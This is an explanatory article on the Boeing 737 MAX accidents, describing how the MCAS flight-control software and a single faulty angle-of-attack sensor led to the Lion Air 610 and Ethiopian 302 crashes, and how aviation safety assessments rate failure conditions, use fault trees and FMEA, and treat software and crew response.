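# Safety assessment of highly automated systems: what the Boeing 737 MAX accidents show about methods for software-heavy design

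## What was MCAS, and what happened on the two flights?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a twin-engine, single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a family first certified in 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first MAX model, the 737-8, in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed into farmland south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly trimmed the aircraft nose-down while the pilots tried to bring the nose up.

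Before an automated function like MCAS is approved for flight, engineers have to predict how often it will fail, what its failures will do to the aircraft and how the crew will respond, and for MCAS those predictions were wrong.

### Stall, elevator, stabilizer and trim

The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the top of the wing and lift drops. This is called a stall, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

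The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which swing to line up with the airflow. If the computer on one side calculates from its vane that a stall is near, the stick shaker, a motor with an off-centre weight, shakes the control column. The vane's reading is also used to calculate the airspeed and altitude displayed on its side, so a wrong reading will distort those figures too.

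Two surfaces on the tail control pitch. The larger one, the horizontal stabilizer, pivots as a whole. The elevators are smaller panels hinged to its rear edge, and the pilot moves them with the control column. Pulling the column back raises the nose. To avoid pulling or pushing on the column continuously, the pilot trims the airplane by moving the stabilizer until the column needs no force. Switches on each control wheel run an electric motor that moves the stabilizer. Pilots can also move it by hand with a wheel on either side of the central stand, which turns visibly whenever the stabilizer moves.

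A scale in the cockpit shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator. The scale runs from 0 (full nose-down trim) to about 17, and at 4 units the stabilizer is parallel to the aircraft's centreline. The two accident flights took off at 6.6 and 5.6 units. If the stabilizer is trimmed too far nose-down, the elevators can no longer hold the nose up, however hard the pilots pull.

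Two stabilizer cutout switches are behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT cuts power to the trim motor, so neither the software nor the pilots' electric switches can move the stabilizer, and only the hand wheel works. Pilots use the cutout switches to stop a "runaway stabilizer", in which the trim moves without their command.

### Why Boeing added the function

The MAX burns less fuel than its predecessor, the 737 NG, largely because of its new engines. These engines are also bigger, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, the engines and their casings push the nose up. According to the preliminary summary of the FAA's post-accident review (FAA, 2020), this meant that near a stall and in hard manoeuvres, pilots would have needed less force to pull back the control column than regulations require. Airliners hardly ever fly in these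 conditions, but the MAX still had to comply.

Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and dealt with the rest in software. Earlier 737s already had a speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer automatically to help hold a steady speed in manual flight. Boeing extended this system with MCAS, which was meant to correct how the control column felt. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS would move the stabilizer, the largest control surface on the tail, to trim the nose down a little, so that a pilot who wanted to keep pulling had to pull harder.

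Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed windup turns, banked turns that the pilot steadily tightens. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how Boeing then modified the software to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speed. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), dates that decision to March 2016. Boeing wanted the aircraft to behave better as it approached a low-speed stall with its flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) retracted. A tail surface has less effect at low speed and must move farther for the same effect, and Boeing increased the largest MCAS command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

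### The logic as delivered

KNKT described the software as it stood at the time of the accidents, and the FAA (2020) gave the rates and limits in the final summary of its review. Put together, the logic ran like this:

1. The aircraft has two flight control computers, and MCAS is active only in the one that is master for that flight. The left computer is master when the aircraft powers up, and the role then alternates from flight to flight. Each computer receives the angle of attack from the vane on its own side. MCAS therefore worked from one vane and made no comparison with the other.
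2. MCAS could act only in manual flight, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up.
3. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, which varied with Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The size of the command depended on the angle and the Mach number. At low speed it could reach 2.5 degrees.
4. Once the angle fell again, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its starting position and reset itself.
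5. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches. Letting go of the switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command, starting from wherever the stabilizer now was.

In a real windup turn, the angle of attack dropped when the pilot eased off, and the sequence ended at the fourth step. But a broken vane could keep reading high for the rest of the flight. Every press of the trim switches, however short, then led to another nose-down command five seconds after the pilot let go.

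According to KNKT, the reset rested on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim. Each new command would then start from the same safe position. But if a full command moves the stabilizer from 5 units to 2.5 and the pilot restores only half a unit, the next command moves it from 3 to 0.5, close to the limit of its travel.

On every 737, pulling the column back normally interrupts nose-down trim, because the two movements oppose each other. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified the column switching on the first officer's side to suppress the interruption while MCAS was active, and pulling harder would not stop MCAS. The electric trim also runs fast with the flaps out and slowly with them up. MCAS used the fast speed with the flaps up, while the pilots' switches used the slow one, so undoing a nine-second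 MCAS command took more than nine seconds.

In a safety assessment, a manufacturer works out before certification how systems can fail, alone or in combination, what each failure would do to the aircraft, and whether the dangerous failures are rare enough or well enough contained. On both accident flights, MCAS worked as specified for the angle-of-attack data it received.

The recorded data closely match the MCAS logic. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full command of 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds. The first MCAS command on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds and left the stabilizer 2.5 units below its starting position.

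### 28 October 2018: the flight that landed

From 26 October, warning flags replaced the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display in the Lion Air aircraft. On 28 October, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack vane and its sensor unit. The replacement was a repaired part that read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

The aircraft left for Jakarta that night as flight 043. The stick shaker started at liftoff and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. An alert showed that the two airspeed displays disagreed. The captain compared both with the standby instruments, concluded that the left display was wrong, and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were working correctly.

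Once the flaps were up, MCAS commanded nose-down trim for ten seconds. The captain had looked down to pick up the handbook of emergency checklists when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat called out that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the control column heavy. He trimmed nose-up, but a few seconds after he stopped, the stabilizer moved nose-down again by itself. After three such movements, he said the column was too heavy to hold.

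The captain treated this as a runaway stabilizer and moved the switches to CUTOUT. A few minutes later he restored the power, and the nose-down trim came back almost at once. He cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. None of the three checklists he had used contained an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, and he continued to Jakarta.

After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that gives the column its artificial feel. He did not report that the stick shaker had activated, which he took to be a result of the other faults, or that the crew had used the cutout switches. Engineers flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and ran tests, which the aircraft passed. They released it for service at 2:30 a.m. with the faulty sensor still installed.

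### 29 October 2018: Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta at about 6.20 the next morning, bound for Pangkal Pinang, with a different crew and the captain flying. Neither the manual nor the pilots' training had covered MCAS. The two vanes' readings again differed by about 21 degrees, and the stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted. Within a minute the first officer had called out disagreements in airspeed and altitude, and he had to ask the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude.

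When the crew retracted the flaps, automatic trim ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up. MCAS could not act with the flaps extended, and they stayed out for nearly two minutes while the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. KNKT found nothing on the voice recording to suggest that either pilot had connected the flaps with the trim. The crew retracted the flaps a second time, and MCAS resumed.

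For the next five minutes the captain kept countering MCAS. It would trim nose-down for a few seconds, he would interrupt it and trim nose-up, often for five or six seconds, and about five seconds after he stopped, it would start again. For most of that time his inputs brought the stabilizer back above 5 units. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist aloud and answering the controller, who kept giving them new headings. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots between the second flap retraction and the end of the recording.

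A little over a minute before the end, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter, and the stabilizer did not recover between commands. KNKT's figures for the last 54 seconds are these:

| Seconds before the recording ended | Trim input | Stabilizer position afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Automatic nose-down, 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) |
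| 46 | First officer nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 | MCAS nose-down, about 3 seconds, then first officer nose-up, 1 second | 2.9 |
| 35 | First officer nose-up, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS nose-down, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 18 | First officer nose-up, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 11 | MCAS nose-down, 4 seconds | 0.3 |
| 8 | First officer nose-up, 2 seconds | not stated |
| 1 | MCAS nose-down, until the recording ended | near 0 |

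Over the same period, the force on the first officer's column rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then 93 (about 42 kilograms). He said twice that the aircraft was flying down. By the end, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute from a height of just over 3,000 feet.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive, but the aircraft stayed in service. The directive required crews who encountered uncommanded nose-down trim to follow a revised runaway stabilizer procedure, which relied on the cutout switches.

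### 10 March 2019: Ethiopian Airlines 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi at 8.38 am local time. Both vanes read normally during the take-off run, but the left one began giving false readings just after lift-off, according to the timeline in EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators. Its reading climbed to 35.7 degrees and then jumped to 74.5 in three quarters of a second. The right vane read about 15, a difference of 59 degrees. The NTSB concluded that the left vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. In comments published in January 2023, the NTSB complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left out of their report the evidence it had given them for this.

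The left stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude shown on the captain's side fell below the true values. The captain, who was flying, tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it stayed on for about half a minute, and the crew began to retract the flaps during that time. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on. The autopilot then disconnected by itself, and the flaps finished retracting four seconds later.

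MCAS's first command came at once, ran for nine seconds and left the stabilizer at 2.1 units, with the captain pulling back with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which moved the stabilizer back by 0.2 units. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, the second command began. He interrupted it and trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, but this only brought the stabilizer back to 2.3 units, less than half its take-off setting. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and at about 8:40:38 they cut the power to the trim motor. MCAS issued a third command five seconds later, but the stabilizer did not move.

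That stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim, with no electric power to correct it. To stay level, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds over the next two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pulled and dropped when one let up. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, which set off another warning that lasted for the rest of the flight. The crew asked to return to the airport and began a turn. About a minute before impact, they went back over the earlier caution lights, and the captain named the left vane.

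At 8.43 the pilots tried the autopilot once more, without success. The recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, which could only happen with the cutout switches back in their normal position. Power had returned to the trim motor, so MCAS could move the stabilizer again. According to the EAIB, the fourth MCAS command came about five seconds after the second input and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1 in five seconds. Within a few seconds the nose had gone from half a degree above the horizon to nearly eight degrees below it. The recording ended 23 seconds after the command began, with the aircraft diving at more than 40 degrees and 500 knots.

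Regulators had no flight recorder data from Ethiopia at first. The FAA compared satellite tracking of flight 302 with the recorder data from Lion Air 610. On 13 March, investigators at the crash site found physical evidence that the aircraft had been in a configuration that allowed MCAS to act, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX that day.

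## How does a safety assessment treat an automated function?

The FAA certified the 737 MAX partly on the basis of Boeing's safety assessments, including one of MCAS. Every system on an airliner has to meet the same rule, even the ovens and coffee makers in the galley. Engineers first work out what a function does and how severely a failure would affect the flight. That severity sets a limit on how often the failure may happen, and the engineers then have to show that the design stays within it.

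### The rule, the circular and the industry handbooks

The legal requirement is 14 CFR 25.1309, a section of the US aviation regulations. It concerns "failure conditions", the effects of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in it. In the current wording, published in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous failure condition must be "extremely remote", and a major one "remote". The aircraft must also give the crew the information they need to deal with an unsafe condition in time. The regulation doesn't attach numbers to the probability terms or prescribe a method of analysis.

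The numbers and the outline of a method come from an FAA advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply. According to the NTSB, Boeing's assessments of the MAX followed the edition then in force, *System Design and Analysis* (1988). *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has since replaced it. Neither edition is binding, and a manufacturer may comply in another way if the FAA accepts it.

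For the detailed work, engineers use two handbooks from SAE International, a standards body. ARP4754 covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, including how to write requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and show that the design meets them. ARP4761 explains the methods of safety analysis and includes tutorials. The FAA accepts both when engineers apply them correctly. Two more standards, DO-178 and DO-254, cover the software and electronic hardware within those systems, respectively.

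The fail-safe principle, which predates all of these documents, requires designers to assume that any single part or connection can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. Such a failure must not be catastrophic. Under the 1988 circular, a single failure also should not "significantly reduce the capability of the airplane" or the crew's ability to cope.

The FAA only began assigning probabilities to failures in 1982, when aircraft were taking on more functions whose failure could destroy them. It intended the probabilities to supplement engineering judgment, and they do not override the fail-safe principle. If one broken part can bring the aircraft down, the design is normally unacceptable, even if that part very rarely fails. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient when experience suggests that the failure can happen.

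### Listing the failures and rating them

The assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment (FHA). Engineers list the functions of the whole aircraft and then those of each system. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. At this early stage, they consider what each function does in operation and leave its parts for later.

A complicated system can therefore have a short list of failures. The 2024 circular gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can be dangerous near the ground. The equipment's software may be complex, but its failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions.

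For an automated control function, the list would include failing to act when the function is needed and acting when it is not. These two failures can differ greatly in severity. A function that lowers the nose near a stall is not needed on most flights, so the crew might never notice its absence, but an unwanted nose-down command can come during an ordinary climb.

Engineers then give each failure condition a severity class, according to its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else on board. The 2024 circular pairs the classes with these limits:

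| Severity class | Typical effects | Term for the limit | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
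| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

To get the figure per flight hour, engineers calculate the probability of the failure condition on a flight of average length and divide by that flight's length in hours. Because component failure rates are rarely precise, the FAA may accept a result up to twice the limit for a major failure condition and up to three times the limit for the two more severe classes.

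The limits are far apart. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would occur on average less than once in 300 years. A failure with a one-in-100,000 chance per flight hour would occur about 30 times a year.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in 10 million hours for all system failures. Adding up every possible hazard to check the total against this ceiling proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. They did not apply the figure to single failures, since the fail-safe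 principle already ruled out any that could be catastrophic.

The 1988 circular had only three classes of failure condition: minor, major and catastrophic. "Major" covered probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and the more severe major conditions were supposed to be rarer. According to the NTSB, Boeing used four classes for the MAX, including "hazardous".

Both editions of the circular call the rating of failure conditions "necessarily qualitative". Engineers rely on experience with similar systems and on the judgment of pilots and other specialists, and they may use a simulator when the effects are complex. They also consider anything that would lessen or worsen a failure's effects, such as a backup system or bad weather.

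The crew is one of these factors. If engineers expect the pilots to notice a failure and correct it, they can put it in a lower class than they otherwise would. The 2024 circular warns manufacturers not to use crew action as a substitute for proper design, and asks them to consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all.

### Choosing an architecture

The class and its limit shape the function's architecture, including how many sensors, computers and power supplies it has, how far they are separated, and what happens when sensors or computers disagree. The FAA lists eleven techniques for making a design fail-safe and says that one alone is seldom enough. They include backup systems, warnings, crew procedures and built-in limits on what a failure can do. A cap on how far software may move a control surface would be one such limit.

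A backup only helps if it does not fail together with what it backs up. Two sensors might ice over together, or the same technician might calibrate both wrongly. Engineers call this a common cause and look for it in several ways. A zonal analysis examines equipment installed close together, where a leak or a loose cable could affect more than one system. A particular risks analysis examines the effects of outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning. A common mode analysis checks whether failures that the assessment treats as separate could have the same origin, such as a mistake in specification, manufacture or maintenance.

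The 2024 circular also lists the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems as a possible common cause. The corresponding list in the 1988 circular does not mention sensors. Under the 2024 definition, failures count as a single failure if engineers cannot show that they are independent. The fail-safe principle then applies to them, so their combined effect must not be catastrophic.

### Failure modes and fault trees

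Once engineers have a design, they check whether it meets the limits. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. An analyst takes one part at a time, asks how it could fail, and traces the effects through the system to the aircraft. For example, a sensor might send no signal, freeze at one value, or read too high. The method helps find hidden failures, which nobody would notice until something else went wrong.

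A modern electronic unit has too many components to examine individually, so analysts often treat a whole block of circuitry as one item and ask how its function could fail. An FMEA of components also tends to cover only the most common kinds of failure. The FAA suggests ways to compensate, such as assuming that every failure of the block leads to the dangerous result.

Fault tree analysis works from the top down, starting with an unwanted event and tracing back through its possible causes. An AND gate in the tree means that all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, to find the combinations of failures that could cause an accidental launch (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements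 Generation and Analysis*).

An example from the Bell study is a hot-water tank that bursts. For this to happen, the relief valve must fail to open, and the heating must also fail to switch off. The heating stays on if the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve fails. The smallest combinations that burst the tank, called minimal cut sets, are the relief valve together with any one of those three parts. If the failures are independent and rare, the arithmetic is simple. Probabilities are multiplied at an AND gate and added at an OR gate:

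P(burst) ≈ P(relief valve) × [P(temperature device) + P(controller) + P(gas valve)]

The relief valve appears in every minimal cut set, so halving its failure rate would halve the risk of a burst tank.

Hidden failures need more care because they can last for many flights. The FAA's 2024 circular gives an example in which two failures together are catastrophic. The first occurs once in 10 million hours, so its probability on a flight of two and a half hours is 1 in 4 million. The second occurs four times in a million hours but can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present may reach 4 in 1,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a billion. The FAA still rejects the combination, because a limit it added in 2024 allows hidden failures of this kind a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

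A fault tree contains only the causes the analyst has thought of. Thomas complains that the method gives little guidance on how to find them or when to stop looking. He cites a real fault tree for a collision-avoidance system, which covered the cases where no alert appears and where the controller mistakes an alert for a false alarm, but omitted the case where the controller does not see the alert. Thomas was working on a competing method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), but the omission is visible in the tree itself.

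### A toy example: one sensor or two?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an automated function pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. The sensor gives a falsely high value once in 100,000 flight hours, and each false value triggers an unwanted command. Each flight lasts one hour, and the aircraft will crash unless the pilots correct the command.

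With one sensor, the unwanted command has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. This meets the limit for a major failure condition but is 100 times too high for a hazardous one and 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic one. If the condition is catastrophic, a more reliable sensor would not normally solve the problem, because a single failure must not be able to cause it.

**Two independent sensors.** Now the function compares two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. An unwanted command requires both to be wrong on the same flight. Assume, to be cautious, that two wrong values always agree:

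1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

This is ten times better than the catastrophic limit. However, the function is now lost whenever either sensor fails, about twice in 100,000 hours, and engineers would have to rate this loss separately. The loss matters only if the aircraft needs the function on that flight, and data on how often that happens can be poor. For example, the FAA lists both 1 in 100 and 4 in a million as the proportion of flights that reach a condition requiring a stall warning, a difference of a factor of 2,500.

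**Two sensors with a shared cause.** Suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures come from something that affects both in the same way, such as a calibration error. The probability of such a failure is

1% × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million

The independent failures still contribute only about 1 in 10 billion, so the shared cause now accounts for 99.9% of the risk. The total is about 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would only reduce the total to about 1 in 100 million, if the shared proportion stayed the same. A third sensor would not help if the same cause affected it too. To meet the limit, engineers would have to reduce the shared proportion from 1% to just under 0.01%.

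**Adding the pilot.** Suppose now that the pilots fail to recover from an unwanted command 1 time in 100. The risk of a crash is the risk of the command multiplied by 1/100. The table compares this with less favourable figures:

| Design | Unwanted command, per flight hour | Crash if pilots fail 1 time in 100 | Crash if pilots fail 1 time in 10 | Crash if pilots fail 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
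| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 20 billion |
| Two sensors, 1% shared cause | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 million |

The design with the shared cause just meets the one-in-a-billion target if pilots fail 1 time in 100, and misses it by a factor of ten if they fail 1 time in 10. A fleet flying 3 million hours a year with one sensor per aircraft would receive about 30 unwanted commands a year. It would lose an aircraft roughly every three years if pilots failed 1 time in 100, and 15 aircraft a year if they failed half the time.

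Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the faulty sensor does not make the pilots more likely to fail. On both accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker and distorted the captain's speed and altitude displays. A figure measured on pilots who faced only the unwanted command would be too optimistic for such a flight.

A real assessment would not include the figure of 1 in 100. Both editions of the FAA's circular say that calculating the probability of crew errors is not feasible. According to Thomas, Boeing tried as early as 1968 to measure pilot errors in simulators for use in fault trees, but found the work slow and painful and people too complex to assess accurately.

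Assessors make a yes-or-no judgment instead. Under the 1988 circular, a manufacturer could take "credit" for the correct response if the crew could deal with the failure in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. In the toy example, this replaces 1 in 100 with zero. The unwanted command is then no longer catastrophic. Engineers might rate it major, and the design with one sensor would pass. Without the credit, the command must be 10,000 times rarer, and the design fails.

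### How software enters the assessment

The toy example contains no failure rate for software. Sensors and relays break or wear out, and engineers can estimate a rate from past failures. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the beginning and takes effect whenever certain inputs occur. The FAA's definitions reflect this difference. A "failure" means that a part no longer works as intended, while an "error" is a mistake in the requirements, design or code. An error can cause a failure but does not count as one.

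The 1988 circular said that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in software after testing. It therefore kept software out of the probability calculations and referred manufacturers to DO-178. Thomas found that analysts often leave software errors out of a fault tree, or put them in a single box marked "software failure" without breaking it down further.

The assessment assigns software a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must specify, build and check it. The levels under DO-178 run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, to E, for software with no effect on safety. A major failure condition calls for level C. Developers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements, test it against them and keep records. Higher levels require more checks, with more of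 them done by people who did not write the code. Level A describes the work that went into the software and does not mean that it fails only once in a billion hours.

A second computer running the same program also does not protect against a software error, because both copies contain the same mistake and respond to the same input in the same way. In the toy example, this corresponds to a shared proportion of 100%.

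If developers do all this well, they have good evidence that the code meets its requirements. Engineers must still assess, at the level of the whole system, whether an aircraft that behaves as required is safe. Under ARP4754 and the 2024 circular, engineers should validate that the requirements are complete and correct, but this validation depends on the hazards that people have already identified. If nobody has considered a command that repeats for as long as a sensor reads high, there may be no requirement to prevent it and no test for it.

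MCAS, which worked as specified on both accident flights, fits this description. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, quotes a 2022 paper by Daniels and Tudor, who trace the accidents to flawed requirements. Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should focus on writing better requirements, and they recommend formal methods, which express requirements in a precise language so that tools can check them for gaps and contradictions.

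Appicharla objects that this diagnosis is incomplete, because an account of the accidents must also cover the decisions by managers and organisations that allowed the flawed requirements through. This is a fair criticism of better requirements as a complete remedy, since a tool can only check requirements against each other and against the information people have given it about the aircraft. The objection does not contradict the finding that the code met its requirements, which means that a software check comparing the two would have passed MCAS.

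### How the severity class decides what follows

The severity class determines how much analysis engineers have to do, as well as the probability limit. In the 2024 circular, a minor failure condition needs little beyond the FHA and a review of the design and installation. For a major one, a similar review and a good service record are usually enough if the system closely resembles one already in use and its failures would have the same effects. Otherwise, engineers make a qualitative assessment, and for a complex system without backups they sometimes need an FMEA with failure rates. Hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions each require a detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities, unless the system is simple and conventional or engineers can show that it is very similar to an earlier design.

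The 1988 circular was less strict about major failure conditions. It said that experienced judgment, backed by a design review and a satisfactory record on other aircraft, was "often sufficient" for a system that was not complex. For the more severe major failure conditions, engineers often added calculations if the system was complex, had too little service experience or differed significantly from conventional ones. The circular also told them to ignore the complexity of the software when deciding whether a system was complex, because DO-178 covered software separately. A new function made up mostly of software on existing equipment could therefore look simpler than it was.

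Hampton and Daniels (2021) write in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* that a "major" rating required the failure condition to have a probability of no more than 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, which a single device can usually achieve, and the software to meet level C. They add that neither requirement called for a detailed FMEA or fault tree of individual component failures. According to the NTSB, the requirements for crew procedures and training also depend on the rating.

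In the toy example, a "major" rating would allow one sensor, level C software and an assessment based largely on judgment. A "catastrophic" rating would require level A software, at least a second source of information or some other protection against a single failure, and normally a fault tree with a search for common causes. The function would be the same in both cases, and the requirements would depend on a judgment, made near the start of the project, about what its failure would do and how the pilots would respond.

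If the rating is too low, nobody has to draw the detailed fault tree that might reveal that the failure has worse effects than expected. The process offers some protection against this, because the 2024 circular tells engineers to update the FHA as the design develops, and both editions tell manufacturers to seek the FAA's agreement on the ratings early. These steps help only if someone reconsiders what the failure would do to the aircraft and its crew.

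The 1988 circular did not require tests to confirm that a failure was catastrophic, because that was already the strictest rating. A lower rating depended on evidence that the aircraft and crew could cope with the failure. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation "major" in normal flight, based partly on evidence from pilots in an engineering simulator.

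## Why was an MCAS malfunction rated only "major"?

Boeing first assessed an MCAS malfunction in late 2012, more than four years before the FAA certified the aircraft. MCAS could then move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. As part of the preliminary functional hazard assessment, pilots flew the malfunction in a Boeing engineering simulator with a moving cockpit. KNKT examined two of the failure conditions the pilots tried. In the first, MCAS activated when it should not have and moved the stabilizer nose-down as far as it could. In the second, the stabilizer ran nose-down for three seconds, the time Boeing allowed for the pilots to respond. Boeing rated both conditions "major".

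Boeing rated the opposite failure, in which MCAS does not act when the aircraft needs it, as "minor", with a permitted probability of 1 in 1,000. JATR questioned whether this was strict enough. The MAX relied on MCAS to meet the handling rules, and a "minor" rating does not require anyone to calculate a function's reliability.

### What the simulator pilots faced

The pilots faced the malfunction in two situations. One was level flight, which is part of the "normal flight envelope", the range of speeds and manoeuvres that airliners use routinely. The other was a windup turn, the tightening turn for which Boeing had designed MCAS. This turn is part of the "operational flight envelope", which includes rarer and more demanding conditions.

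The test engineers simulated the malfunction by moving the stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and they felt the column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it, so the engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. The stick shaker did not go off, and no alerts warned that the airspeed or altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB did not find these effects in Boeing's safety assessment of the stabilizer trim either.

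Each test began with the aircraft in trim. The engineers let the stabilizer run to the MCAS limit and beyond before the pilots intervened, and the pilots could still recover with the elevator alone. The pilots also had the electric trim and the cutout switches but did not need them.

In 2019 Boeing told investigators why it had rated the malfunction "major". Boeing said pilots would readily notice an unwanted stabilizer movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it. That procedure ends with trimming by hand. JATR tried the simulator in 2019 and found that it could not show how hard this might be, because its hand wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft.

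Boeing's conclusion was reasonable for a single movement of 0.6 degrees. KNKT puts the stabilizer's maximum nose-down movement at 4.2 degrees, so a full MCAS command used a seventh of it. Boeing's assumptions about pilots also followed FAA guidance, and KNKT describes them as the industry standard.

Setting the cause aside is also normal in a functional hazard assessment. But a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS and gave the crew several other problems at the same moment, and severity depends partly on how much the crew has to deal with. Engineers would normally trace such side effects in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).

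According to KNKT, only "hazardous" and "catastrophic" failure conditions required an FMEA and a fault tree. Boeing considered uncommanded MCAS "major", so it did not draw a fault tree specifically for that condition.

KNKT believes that an FMEA would have revealed that MCAS depended on a single point of failure. That seems likely, since an FMEA involves working out what happens when each part fails. It is less certain that an FMEA would also have changed the rating, because someone would still have had to consider the MCAS command and the cockpit alerts together and ask how a crew would cope with both.

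### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

After Boeing raised the limit in March 2016, MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones. The rate of movement, 0.27 degrees per second, gives the rest of this table:

| | Original design | Revised design, high speed | Revised design, low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single command | 0.6 degrees | 0.65 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
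| Time to complete it | 2.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Share of the 4.2 degrees available | 14% | 15% | 60% |
| Position after three seconds | At the limit | At the limit | About a third of the way |

The revised design made safety depend much more on how quickly the pilots responded. In the original design, MCAS completed a full command in less than the three seconds allowed for the pilots to respond. Because of its built-in limit, it would have moved the stabilizer no farther even if they took ten seconds. In the revised design, at low speed, the stabilizer would move 0.8 degrees if the crew responded after three seconds and 2.5 degrees if they responded after ten.

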